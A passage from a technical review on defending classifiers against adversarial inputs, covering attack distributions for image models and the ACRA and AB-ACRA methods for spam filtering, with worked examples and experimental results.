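The constants c₁ and c₂ set the importance of staying close to the original and of causing an error, respectively. A large change is possible if it raises the loss enough, much as a spammer will accept more changes if they improve his chances.

These formulas give the attack distribution only up to a constant that depends on the original input x. To compute the constant, the defender would have to integrate over every possible attack on x. It cancels when she compares two attacks on the same original, but not when she uses Bayes' rule to compare two originals for the same attacked input. For images the integral is intractable, so she can only simulate attacks.

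### Mixtures of attacks

A defender who can't decide between attack methods can give each one a probability πₖ:

p(x'|x) = Σ πₖ pₖ(x'|x), summed over the methods k

To simulate an attack, she picks a method at random and runs it. She can evaluate the mixture if she can evaluate every component.

Arce and colleagues give Gaussian noise a probability of 0.4 and three one-step gradient attacks 0.2 each. The noise represents unattacked inputs. The first attack raises the usual loss. The second uses a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which compares the model's score for the correct label with its highest score for a wrong one. The third is designed to make the model uncertain.

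A mixture offers some protection if the defender is wrong about which method the attacker is most likely to use. If she gave his actual method a probability of 5%, the mixture's density for his attack is at least a twentieth of what it would be if she had known his method. This protection covers only the methods on her list, with the settings she chose for them. In this mixture, for example, all three gradient attacks take one step of the same length.

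### Networks that generate perturbations

Instead of choosing a method, the defender can train a second network to produce perturbations. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, look for the distribution p(δ) of perturbations δ around each training example that maximises

the average of loss(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and λ is the weight on the entropy term. Without this term, the best distribution would put all its probability on a single worst perturbation, because an average can't exceed the maximum. With λ = 0.01, attacked images drawn from the learned distribution were on average 1.95 apart, compared with 1.56 for images produced by PGD restarted from random points.

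Dong and colleagues tried two kinds of generator. The explicit kind reads x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each pixel, from which

δ = ε · tanh(u), with u ~ N(μ, diag(σ²))

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε. It is also invertible, which makes the density easy to calculate. For pixel j it is

p(δⱼ) = N(uⱼ; μⱼ, σⱼ²) / [ε(1 − tanh²(uⱼ))]

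and the defender multiplies these values over all pixels. The implicit kind takes x and some random numbers z and outputs the perturbation directly, δ = g(z, x). This allows distributions of almost any shape but provides no density, so she can only simulate. The extra flexibility brought no benefit on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with the explicit generator classified 50.0% of images correctly under every attack in the test set, and those trained with the implicit one 49.8%. On this evidence, a defender who may later want to evaluate p(x'|x) loses little by choosing the explicit kind.

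Arce and colleagues use a simpler generator. It takes the image and its label and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian perturbation, so the perturbation's density can again be evaluated. They alternate between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and training the classifier on the generator's output. They present this as a way to avoid assuming a fixed attack strategy, but the method still assumes that the attacker wants to raise the loss and knows the current model, because the generator learns by attacking that model.

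Neither generator learns from recorded attacks. A defender with an archive of past attacks could fit an explicit generator by maximising p(x'|x) over them, but she would need the clean original of each attack, which she will rarely have.

### An attacker who doesn't know the model

The gradient in each of these attacks depends on θ. If the defender uses her own θ, she describes an attacker who knows her model exactly. Otherwise she can suppose that he attacks a guess, θ̃, and average over the guesses he might make:

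p(x'|x) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x'|x, θ̃ₖ), with K guesses θ̃₁, …, θ̃_K

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* suggests drawing the attacker's guesses about the model from the defender's posterior, p(θ|D), using Langevin dynamics on the parameters instead of the pixels. If the attacker might not even know what type of model she uses, he can attack an ensemble, for example a logistic regression with some probability and a neural network otherwise. She can evaluate the attack distribution averaged over the guesses if she can evaluate it for each guess.

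Sampling the attacker's guesses from the defender's posterior assumes that the attacker has her training data and architecture but not her final parameters. An attacker without the data would be less certain, so these guesses may be too close to her actual parameters. The defender also has to keep the attacker's guess separate from the parameters she predicts with. The paper's training algorithm instead trains each draw of θ on an attack against that same draw, which is closer to assuming an attacker who knows the model.

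Assuming that the attacker fully knows the model is usually cautious in training. Dong and colleagues found that their networks were more accurate against attacks designed for a different network. The assumption is less obviously cautious at prediction time. If the attacker worked from a different model, his changes may look nothing like the attack the defender would expect on the true original input, and she will then give that input too little weight.

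### Inferring the manipulation itself

The methods so far describe how x becomes x'. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead give the manipulation a variable of its own, m. In their model, called deep CAMA, three independent causes produce the observed image: the label y, the manipulation m, and everything else, z, such as handwriting style. In this report's notation,

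p(x', y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x'|y, z, m)

The clean input is the image that the same y and z would produce with m = 0. An attacker can change m but not y or z, so a valid attack never changes the true label.

Training on clean data fixes m at 0. When a new image arrives, one network, q(m|x'), proposes a value of m, and another, q(z|x', y, m), proposes several values of z for each possible label c. The score for label c is

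log Σ p(x'|c, zₖ, m) p(c) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ|x', c, m), summed over the proposed values zₖ

and rescaling the exponentials of the scores to add up to 1 gives the label probabilities. The model can evaluate p(x'|y, z, m) for any given m and z, but has to approximate the integral over them by sampling. The defender never needs to list possible originals, because she infers m and z instead.

The defender can also adapt the model to a manipulation that was absent from its training data. Zhang, Zhang and Li retrain only the parts connected to m, the variable that represents the manipulation, using altered test images without labels. For digits shifted vertically, 1% of the altered test images was enough. When the training data included shifted digits, setting m to 0 moved the digits back to the centre without changing their identity. Retraining raised accuracy on MNIST by 20 to 40 percentage points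 under the fast gradient sign method and PGD attacks.

They acknowledge that the design doesn't really cover those two attacks, because it assumes that the manipulation is independent of the label, but a gradient attack depends on both the label and the model under attack. The assumption also fails for spam, because only spammers manipulate their messages.

Deep CAMA also scaled badly. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Deep CAMA's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was below 50%. The paper's successor to Deep CAMA models both the image and the features that a pretrained network extracts from it. Its accuracy stays above 80% under a weak PGD attack and is about 50% under one twice as large. It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from inferring the manipulation,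 m, because the training objective fixes m at 0 and contains no term for the network that infers it.

*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses no attack model. It separates the features that determine the label from those that don't, treats any perturbation as part of the second group, and predicts the label from the first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that modelling particular types of attack limits robustness to other types. This is a serious objection to an attack distribution built from one or two methods. But without an attack model, a defender can't use what she knows about her attacker.

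### How a poor choice shows

The best-known failure is an attack distribution too narrow to include the real attack. Dong and colleagues trained a network only on one-step attacks. It classified 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the same kind of attack but only 0.12% under 20-step PGD, although both attacks had the same size limit.

At prediction time, a narrow attack distribution produces confident mistakes. Suppose the true original lies at a distance of 2 from the observed image and a wrong one at 1.8, with both equally common in clean data. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the wrong original gets about 1.5 times the weight of the true one. With σ = 0.1, it gets about 3 × 10¹⁶ times the weight, so the true original has almost no effect on the prediction.

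A distribution can also include the real attack but make it far too rare. The Langevin model that Ding and colleagues use gives every perturbation within the limit a positive density, so it formally covers PGD. Yet on CIFAR-10, a network trained on it fell from 65% accuracy on unaltered images to 11% under PGD. Samples from their simulated attacker, which was close to pure noise because it ran with γ = 0.001, only reduced accuracy to 63%. Harmless perturbations vastly outnumber damaging ones in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a damaging one can be 99 times as likely as any single harmless one and still almost never be sampled.

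Leaving clean inputs out of the training data causes a different problem by making the model less accurate on them. When Arce and colleagues trained only on their generator's output, accuracy on clean digits was 59%, compared with 96% when half the training examples were clean.

The posterior weights add up to 1 even if none of the possible originals explains the observed input well, so a defender can't detect a bad fit from the weights alone. If she can evaluate p(x'|x), she can compare the total before rescaling, Σ p(x'|x) p(x), with the totals for attacks simulated from her own model. A much lower total for a real input suggests an attacker she didn't allow for. If she can only simulate attacks, the equivalent sign is that hardly any of them come close to the observed input.

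## Computing the posterior when the possible originals can be listed

If a spammer can add only one word to a message, the filter's operator can list every possible original. Suppose a message arrives with ten words from the filter's vocabulary. The original was either this message or one of ten versions with a single word missing. With only eleven candidates, the operator can calculate the posterior over clean inputs directly. Naveiro and colleagues developed a method for doing this, called ACRA (adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis).

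ACRA starts from a generative classifier, which models the distribution of inputs for each label. The classifier learns from clean training data how common spam is, p(spam), and how likely any combination of words is in each kind of mail, p(x|spam) and p(x|legitimate). Logistic regression and most neural classifiers are discriminative: they learn p(y|x) directly, so they can label a candidate original but don't estimate how common it is. Naveiro and colleagues used naive Bayes, which multiplies separate probabilities for the presence or absence of each word.

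When a message x' arrives, the operator does the following:

1. List every message x that an allowed attack could turn into x', including x' itself.
2. Use the classifier to find how probable each candidate is in clean spam.
3. Simulate the spammer's decision to estimate the probability that he would turn each candidate into x'.
4. Multiply the two probabilities for each candidate and add up the products.
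5. Weigh the total against the probability of x' in legitimate mail, and choose the label with the highest expected utility.

### Deriving the rule

The operator wants the label ŷ that maximises

Σ u(ŷ, y) p(y|x'), summed over the true labels y

where u(ŷ, y) is her utility when she chooses ŷ and the truth is y. As Rios Insua and colleagues point out, the probability she needs here differs from the one a plain filter calculates. A plain filter calculates how often a clean message with these words is spam. She needs to know how often a message that arrives with these words is spam, and some of those messages started out with different words.

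By Bayes' rule, p(y|x') is proportional to p(y) p(x'|y). The spammer leaves legitimate mail alone, so p(x'|legitimate) comes straight from the classifier. For spam, she adds up all the ways in which x' could have arisen from the listed originals x:

S(x') = Σ p(x'|x, spam) p(x|spam)

Blocking the message has the higher expected utility when S(x') exceeds a threshold t:

t = [u(deliver, legitimate) − u(block, legitimate)] · p(legitimate) · p(x'|legitimate) / ([u(block, spam) − u(deliver, spam)] · p(spam))

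The first bracket in the numerator is what she loses by blocking a legitimate message, and the bracket in the denominator is what she loses by delivering spam. All the uncertainty about the attacker is in S(x').

The derivation also covers an attacker who tampers with legitimate mail, perhaps to get a rival's messages blocked. The operator then replaces p(x'|legitimate) with a second sum of the same form and must model why the attacker would do this. With more than two labels, the operator needs one such sum for each label.

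### The two-word filter

Suppose the filter that checks for one spam word and one harmless word receives a message containing both. Spam makes up 40% of clean mail. The two words appear together in 10% of clean legitimate messages and 5% of clean spam, and 60% of clean spam contains only the spam word.

An operator who ignores the attacker compares 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for spam with 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for legitimate mail. This gives a spam probability of 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, so she delivers the message.

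An operator who allows for the attacker also considers a spam message that originally had only the spam word, to which the spammer added the harmless one. Her model of his costs and beliefs gave a probability of q = 0.5 that he would add it. If a spam message already had both words, he has nothing to add, so it arrives unchanged.

| Possible original | Prior × clean probability | Probability of arriving as x' | Product | Posterior |
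|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, spam word only | 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Spam, both words | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Legitimate, both words | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.20, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of spam is now 0.70, so she blocks the message. The most likely original differs from the message she received.

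Her decision depends on q, but not very delicately. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the two labels tie when

0.4 × (0.05 + 0.60q) = 0.06

which gives q = 1/6. She should block the message for any higher value, so an operator who can only say that q lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9 already knows enough to act.

Unequal errors move this threshold. Naveiro and colleagues tried four utility functions in their experiment. One gives 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. The other three give 1 for a correct decision, −1 for delivering spam, and −2, −5 or −10 for blocking a legitimate message. In the two-word example they lead to these thresholds:

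| Utility of blocking a legitimate message | Block if the spam probability exceeds | Value of q needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (any error scores 0) | 50% | above 0.17 |
| −2 | 60% | above 0.29 |
| −5 | 75% | above 0.67 |
| −10 | 85% | none is high enough |

In the last row, she delivers the message even if she is sure that the spammer always adds the word (q = 1). The spam probability is then only 81%, because some legitimate mail also contains both words.

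### A correction to the plain filter

The ratio of S(x') to p(x'|spam), the value a plain filter would use, measures how much the attacker model changes the evidence for spam. In the two-word example, S(x') is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35, seven times the plain filter's 0.05.

With naive Bayes this factor has a simple form. Let θⱼ be the share of clean spam that contains word j, and let xⱼ be the observed message without that word. Removing the word changes only one term in the naive Bayes product, so xⱼ is (1 − θⱼ)/θⱼ times as common in spam as x'. The factor for an attacker who adds at most one word is therefore

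S(x') / p(x'|spam) = p(he leaves x' alone) + Σ p(he adds j to xⱼ) · (1 − θⱼ)/θⱼ

with the sum running over the words in x'. If a word occurs in 2% of spam, its ratio is 49. Even a 10% chance that the spammer would have added it to xⱼ contributes 4.9 to the factor. The words that best disguise spam are rare in it, so they are also the ones with the highest ratios.

The factor can also be less than 1. This happens when the spammer would almost certainly have altered a message like x' before sending it, and x' contains no word that he is likely to have added.

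### The Spambase experiment

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), a public collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. They recorded only which of 48 words and six punctuation marks or symbols each message contains. The legitimate messages came from filed work and personal mail, so the name "george" and the area code 650 are signs of legitimate mail. An outsider would be unlikely to guess either, but the simulated spammer knew how likely the filter was to block each version of his message and could choose the best word available.

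In each of 100 repetitions, they trained the classifier on 75% of the messages and tested it on the other 25%. Before each test, the spammer could add at most one word to each spam message in the test set. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) also reports that even one added word can significantly reduce a naive Bayes filter's accuracy.

Naveiro and colleagues simulated a spammer who gained 5 when a message was delivered, lost 5 when it was blocked and lost 0.5 for adding a word. Given these values and his taste for risk, adding a word is worthwhile even if it raises his chance of getting through only from 10% to just over 13%. The operator estimated each attack probability from 1,000 simulated spammers.

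With equal penalties for both errors and moderate uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs, ACRA classified 91.9% of the attacked mail correctly, compared with 76.1% for the plain filter. ACRA missed 17.7% of the spam, compared with 50% for the plain filter, and blocked 1.9% of legitimate messages.

Accuracy fell as the operator's uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs grew, because ACRA missed more spam and blocked more legitimate mail. As expected, a higher penalty for blocking legitimate mail led ACRA to block less of it and miss more spam.

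These results come from an almost ideal case for the defender, because the spammer used only attacks she had listed and her distributions were centred on his true values.

### Why it beat the plain filter on untouched mail

ACRA's 91.9% on attacked mail is also higher than the plain filter's 88.6% on unaltered mail. Most of the difference comes from the legitimate mail, which was the same in both tests, rather than from the attack.

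In a related experiment on the same collection, the plain filter blocked 6.6% of legitimate messages. Using that figure, 1,000 typical Spambase messages would produce these errors:

| Error | Plain filter, unaltered mail | ACRA, attacked mail |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages blocked | 40 | 12 |
| Spam messages missed | 75 | 70 |

Naveiro and colleagues attribute the fall in false alarms to the low cost of attacking. This spammer hardly ever sends obvious spam unaltered, so a suspicious-looking message with no sign of alteration is probably legitimate, as in the work of Dalvi and colleagues. In the correction factor, the probability that he leaves such a message unaltered is close to 0, and the remaining terms are small.

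The two-word filter can show the same effect. Suppose 5% of legitimate messages contain only the spam word, and one of them arrives. A plain filter compares 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24 with 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, gets a spam probability of 89% and blocks the message. If the spammer adds the harmless word 95% of the time, only 5% of such spam arrives in this form. A filter that accounts for this compares 0.24 × 0.05 = 0.012 with 0.03 and gets a spam probability of 29%, so the operator delivers the message.

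Naveiro and colleagues also mention a suggestion from neural network research that allowing for an adversary acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. This explanation seems less likely here, because ACRA used the same naive Bayes estimates as the plain filter, trained on the same clean data, and changed only how it combined them.

The improvement therefore depends on the spammer doing what the operator expects. If he stopped adding words, the two-word filter with q = 0.95 would deliver all the spam that contains only the spam word. The experiment ran ACRA only on attacked mail, so the comparison doesn't show that ACRA would beat a plain filter on unattacked mail.

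### How the list grows

The work needed to classify one message is roughly K · L · G, where K is the number of simulated spammers, L is the number of possible originals and G is the work needed to solve one spammer's decision problem. The operator chooses K. L and G depend on what she thinks the spammer can do, and they grow together.

For the message with ten vocabulary words, L is 11 when the spammer can add one word. If he can add two, the original may also lack any pair of the ten words, and L rises to 56. If he can also remove words, any of the 54 vocabulary words may have changed.

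| Most words he can change | Originals if he only adds words | Originals if he adds or removes words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 55 |
| 2 | 56 | 1,486 |
| 3 | 176 | 26,290 |
| Any number | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

For a small limit k and a vocabulary of n words, the list grows roughly as nᵏ, and without a limit it reaches 2ⁿ.

G grows because each simulated spammer has more options to compare. With one added word, a spammer starting from any of the eleven candidates has 45 or 46 options, so the operator evaluates 505 options in total, or 505,000 with 1,000 simulated spammers. With two added words, each spammer has about 1,000 options, and the total for this message rises to about 60 million, roughly 119 times as many.

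### Making the calculation cheaper

The most effective remedy is to rule out attacks that the spammer is unlikely to use. The operator may know that the spammer can't change some words without spoiling his sales pitch, or that each added word is enough of a drawback that he rarely adds many. Each restriction shortens the list, but if she wrongly rules out the attack he used, the list omits the true original.

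She can also simulate attacks for only some of the candidates. Drawing candidates from all clean spam would waste nearly every draw, because few of the messages would be on the list. Naveiro and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which concentrates the draws where they matter. Let Q be the sum of p(x|spam) over the list. The operator draws N candidates from the list, each with probability p(x|spam)/Q, and estimates

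S(x') ≈ (Q/N) Σ p(x'|xₙ, spam)

She now needs simulations for N draws instead of all L candidates. She can reduce the number of simulations further by checking the estimate after each draw, then stopping and blocking the message as soon as the estimate exceeds the threshold t by two standard deviations. A message that she delivers still needs all N draws.

Naveiro and colleagues give running times relative to the full calculation, for sample sizes N expressed as a share of the list:

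| Sample size | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 91.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% | 1.31 | 4.86 |
| 50% | 90.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% | 2.00 | 5.30 |
| 25% | 88.5% | 2.1% | 26.0% | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| 10% | 84.1% | 1.6% | 37.0% | not given | not given |

Halving the number of draws lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and typically halves the time. The mean speed-ups are much higher than the medians because some messages pass the threshold after a few draws. Small samples mainly cause the filter to miss spam, probably because it requires a clear margin before it blocks anything. The margin is wider than necessary because the paper's formula measures the spread of the individual terms, which is larger than the uncertainty in their average.

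The terms of the sum don't depend on one another, so a computer can compute several at once. On a 16-core processor, this made the calculation almost five times as fast. Naveiro and colleagues also suggest simulating the attack probabilities carefully for some pairs of original and altered messages, then fitting a regression to predict the rest, but they don't report testing this.

With samples half the size of the list, they could let the spammer add two words and try two more email collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam:

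| Collection | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, ACRA | Spam missed, plain | Spam missed, ACRA | Legitimate mail blocked by ACRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% | 13.2% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% | 3.9% |

Two words were enough to get every spam message past the plain filter in both new collections. Its 80% accuracy on Ling-Spam came entirely from classifying legitimate mail correctly. ACRA did far better on all three collections, but on Enron-Spam it still blocked about one in eight legitimate messages, which few people would accept from a mail filter. The plain filter blocked 28.3% of legitimate messages in that collection, so much of the problem lies in the underlying classifier.

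ACRA requires a classifier that supplies p(x|y), which makes it hard to substitute a better one. In their review, Rios Insua and colleagues call this a main limitation of the method. Naive Bayes meets the requirement but ignores the tendency of some words to occur together, so it can misjudge the probability of a candidate original, which ACRA uses as a weight. They suggest replacing it with a deep generative model.

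Importance sampling also reduces the number of simulations, but it still needs a list, because calculating Q means adding up p(x|spam) over every candidate. The sum is quick for a few thousand word lists but impossible for MNIST digits if the attacker can change any pixel, because 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. Gallego and colleagues avoid the list by drawing possible originals at random, which also lets the defender keep a discriminative classifier.

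## Sampling possible originals when they cannot be listed

A defender who can't list the possible originals can find them by rejection sampling. She draws a clean input at random, simulates what the attacker would do to it, and keeps it if the result is exactly the input she received. This requires only a source of clean inputs and a program that simulates attacks, so it also works for attacks whose probabilities p(x'|x) she can't calculate.

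### Exact matches

Take the two-word filter again, and a message x' that contains both words. The spammer adds the harmless word to a suitable spam message with probability q = 0.5. If the operator draws 1,000 clean messages and simulates the spammer's choice for each, she can expect these results:

| Clean message drawn | Draws | Draws that end up as x' |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, spam word only | 240 | 120 |
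| Spam, both words | 20 | 20 |
| Legitimate, both words | 60 | 60 |
| Legitimate, spam word only | 30 | 0 |
| All other messages | 650 | 0 |

She keeps 200 draws. Of these, 60% are spam that originally had only the spam word, 10% are spam that originally had both words, and 30% are legitimate. Listing the originals and applying Bayes' rule would give her the same posterior probabilities.

The agreement holds in general. The probability that a single draw produces the original x and then passes the test is p(x) p(x'|x). Adding this up over every x gives the probability that a draw passes at all, which is p(x'). Among the draws she keeps, the share that started as x is therefore

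p(x) p(x'|x) / p(x') = p(x|x')

The proof also shows that a draw passes with probability p(x'), so she needs 1/p(x') draws on average for each one she keeps. That is five draws for the two-word message, but the number grows quickly as inputs get longer.

Suppose that a malware detector describes each program by 76 binary features, and that simulating the attack on a random clean program gives a result that matches the observed program on each feature with probability 0.9, independently. All 76 features then match with probability 0.9⁷⁶, or about 0.00033, so a defender who keeps only exact matches keeps about 1 draw in 3,000. If the features are continuous, as with measurements or audio, an exact match has probability zero and she keeps no draws.

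### Accepting near misses

Approximate Bayesian computation relaxes the test. Let x̃ be the result of the simulated attack. The defender keeps the original x if

φ(s(x̃), s(x')) ≤ δ

where φ is a distance, such as the number of features that differ, and δ is the tolerance. The function s reduces each input to a few summary features, so that she compares only those. Under the same assumption about the 76 features, the tolerance and the summaries have a large effect on the number of draws she needs. Each draw may also require her to solve the attacker's decision problem. If he can change one feature or none, a simulated attacker has 77 options to compare.

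| Test | Draws per kept original | Attack options compared per kept original |
|---|---|---|
| All 76 features, no mismatches | about 3,000 | about 231,000 |
| All 76 features, up to two mismatches | 67 | about 5,200 |
| 12 summary features, up to two mismatches | 1.1 | 87 |

With the tolerance alone she keeps 1 draw in 67, and with 12 summary features as well she keeps 8 in 9. But a test that nearly everything passes provides little information about x'. The draws that she keeps now come from

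p_δ(x|x') ∝ p(x) · P(φ(s(x̃), s(x')) ≤ δ, given x)

If δ is zero and s leaves nothing out, the second factor equals p(x'|x) and the method is exact. As δ grows, the factor approaches 1 for every x, so the kept draws become ordinary draws from clean data and the defence makes the same prediction for every input.

A tolerance of two mismatches across 76 features changes the sample a good deal, because there is one way to match on every feature and 2,850 ways to differ on exactly two. In the example, about 2% of the kept draws match exactly, while 79% differ on two features. The problem is worse when the attacker changes a single feature, because a clean program that differs from x' in one feature passes the test even if the simulated attacker leaves it unchanged. The test then depends less on what the attacker would prefer to do.

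Summaries cause a separate error, which remains even when the tolerance is zero. Suppose the operator of the two-word filter compares only the spam word. She keeps 350 of the 1,000 draws instead of 200, and 260 of them are spam, so she estimates the probability of spam at 74%. She would get the same estimate for a message without the harmless word, because both messages have the same summary. The correct probabilities are 70% with the harmless word and 80% without it.

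A defender with a fixed amount of computing time has to trade these errors against noise, because a stricter test leaves her with fewer draws, and an average over a few draws varies a lot by chance. She can tighten the tolerance in stages and check whether the predictions are still changing when she runs out of time.

In their spam experiment with 54 words, Rios Insua and colleagues chose the summaries by permutation importance, which measures how much a classifier's accuracy drops when one word's values are shuffled across emails. They kept the 11 most important words and set δ to 1, which allows one mismatch in the algorithm as printed. If each word matched with probability 0.9, about 7 in 10 draws would pass. The choice makes sense if the spammer tampers with the words that matter most to the classifier, but changes to the other 43 words don't affect the comparison.

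### AB-ACRA

AB-ACRA combines this sampling scheme with the model of the attacker as a decision maker. To classify an input x', the defender does the following:

1. Draw a clean input x, either from stored data or from a generative model fitted to them.
2. Draw its label y from the classifier's probabilities p(y|x). If the label is one that the attacker has no reason to disguise, set x̃ = x.
3. Otherwise, draw one set of values for the attacker's utilities and beliefs, find his best attack under those values and let x̃ be the result.
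4. Keep x if the summaries of x̃ and x' are within the tolerance.
5. Repeat until N originals have passed, average p(y|xₙ) over them, and choose the label with the highest expected utility.

When the originals could be listed, the operator simulated 1,000 spammers for each candidate to estimate the probability of each attack. Here one simulated attacker per draw is enough, because attacks he is more likely to choose produce matches more often. The classifier can be discriminative, since the procedure uses only p(y|x) from it.

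The last step contains an approximation. In the two-word example, a clean message with only the spam word is spam with probability 89%, and a clean message with both words is spam with probability 25%. Of the kept originals, 60% have only the spam word and 40% have both, so the average is 63%. But 140 of the 200 kept draws, or 70%, are spam. The average is too low because it doesn't account for the fact that any message the spammer altered must be spam. The operator could avoid this by recording the label drawn in step 2 and counting how many of the kept labels are spam. With few draws the count is noisier than the average, so the approximation may still be worthwhile.

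Rios Insua and colleagues kept 20 sampled originals for each message. Their test was severe in one respect, because the simulated spammer knew the classifier's true probabilities. The spammer estimated how the classifier would treat each altered message by averaging its output over 40 random messages within two word changes. But the operator's distributions for the spammer's beliefs were centred on the true values, so the test is little evidence of how well the defence works when the operator has misjudged the spammer.

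Gallego and colleagues call their use of approximate Bayesian computation an initial procedure and say that large problems need a method that works during training. The reasons, according to Rios Insua and colleagues, are that the sampler can converge very slowly and its tolerance needs careful tuning. They add that for high-dimensional data such as images, even the first step is difficult because it requires a generative model that produces realistic clean inputs.

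A defender can reduce the waste by guiding the search. Sequential versions of the method start with a population of draws from clean data and improve it in rounds until it fits the observation. But as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) points out, each new observation needs a fresh population and new rounds. This is less of a problem for a scientist with one dataset than for a mail filter, which would have to repeat the process for every message.

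### Weighing training examples

If the defender can evaluate p(x'|x), she doesn't have to wait for matches. She can take a fixed set of clean examples and weight each by how well it explains x'. Arce and colleagues do this with the training data, which spares them from building a generative model. Let x₁, …, x_N be training examples and θ₁, …, θ_S draws from the posterior over the model's parameters. Their offline version is

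p(y|x') ≈ (1/S) Σₛ Σᵢ wₛᵢ p(y|xᵢ, θₛ), with wₛᵢ = p(x'|xᵢ, θₛ) / Σₖ p(x'|xₖ, θₛ)

For each draw of the parameters, the weights on the examples add up to 1. The S predictions then count equally. This assumes that a single new input provides almost no information about θ, so the defender can learn the parameters in advance and not update them afterwards.

The online version drops that assumption and divides by one total for all the parameter draws together:

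p(y|x') ≈ Σₛ Σᵢ p(y|xᵢ, θₛ) p(x'|xᵢ, θₛ) / Σₛ Σₖ p(x'|xₖ, θₛ)

This is the same as weighting the prediction from θₛ by Lₛ = Σᵢ p(x'|xᵢ, θₛ), which measures how well those parameters explain the input. Suppose two parameter draws have L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 9, and give the digit "2" probabilities of 90% and 20% respectively. The offline version averages these to 55%, while the online version gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%.

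The attacked input can be evidence about θ because a gradient attack follows the slope of a particular model's loss. Parameters gain weight if they make x' look like a typical attack. If the attack distribution doesn't depend on θ, as with plain Gaussian noise, every Lₛ is the same and the two versions agree. The online version is less convincing if the attacker used his own model, since his changes are then better evidence about that model than about the defender's.

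On MNIST digits, with changes of length up to 2, the two versions gave these results:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one step | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Log loss, clean | Log loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Offline | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| Online | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

Under PGD, both versions beat the paper's best training-time defence, which had an accuracy of 0.70 under attack but kept 0.97 on clean digits. A defender who expects few attacks would therefore lose more accuracy from the weighted sums than she gained. If PGD is the only attack, the online version and no defence are equally accurate overall when about 9% of inputs are attacked.

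The log loss measures calibration, or whether the stated probabilities can be trusted. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so lower is better. A model that gave each of the ten digits a 10% probability would score log 10, or about 2.3. Both defences score worse than that even on clean digits, which they classify correctly nearly nine times out of ten. The correct predictions can't have contributed much to the offline version's 10.18, so its wrong predictions must typically have given the true digit a probability of around 10⁻³⁰.

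A defender who uses such probabilities to decide which cases to pass to a person would choose poorly. Arce and colleagues tested this kind of selection by mixing attacked digits with attacked pictures of clothing and keeping the half of the images about which the model was most certain. Both weighted sums did worse than the strongest training-time defences at every strength of attack.

### One hundred candidate originals

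Arce and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing, which they relate to randomised smoothing, a method that averages a model's output over noisy copies of the input. To save memory, they compared each input with a random sample of 100 training images, about ten of each digit. The prediction is a weighted average of the network's outputs for those images. The received image affects only the weights, because the network is never run on it. If the received image is a slanted 7 and none of the sampled 7s has the same slant, a 1 may get most of the weight, even though the undefended network would have classified the 7 correctly.

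The log loss suggests that the predictions are overconfident, although oversmoothing might be expected to spread them over several digits. This is probably because none of the 100 candidates is close to the true original. Two people's 2s usually differ by more than the attack changes an image, so the weights mostly reflect differences in handwriting. Suppose the nearest candidate lies at a distance of 7 from x' and the next at 7.5, and the attack distribution includes Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The nearest then gets about two million times the weight of the other, so the defence treats it as the original even though it is a poor match.

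The same coarseness probably explains part of the robustness. An attack of length 2 does little to change which training images are nearest, so the prediction often stays the same. Results on tabular data fit this explanation. On a wine-quality dataset, the online version's typical error was 1.11 both with and without PGD, while the undefended model's rose from 0.75 to 15.19. On California house prices, the online error was 0.44 in both cases. The undefended model's error was 0.20 on clean data and 0.43 under PGD, so on this dataset the defence more than doubled the clean error and did not reduce the error under PGD. It did help against a stronger attack that mixes two objectives, under which the undefended error was 0.76 and the online error 0.45.

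More candidates would help, and in theory the online estimate converges to the correct predictive distribution as N and S grow. A generative model of clean data, such as a diffusion model, could also generate possible originals much closer to x' than any stored image.

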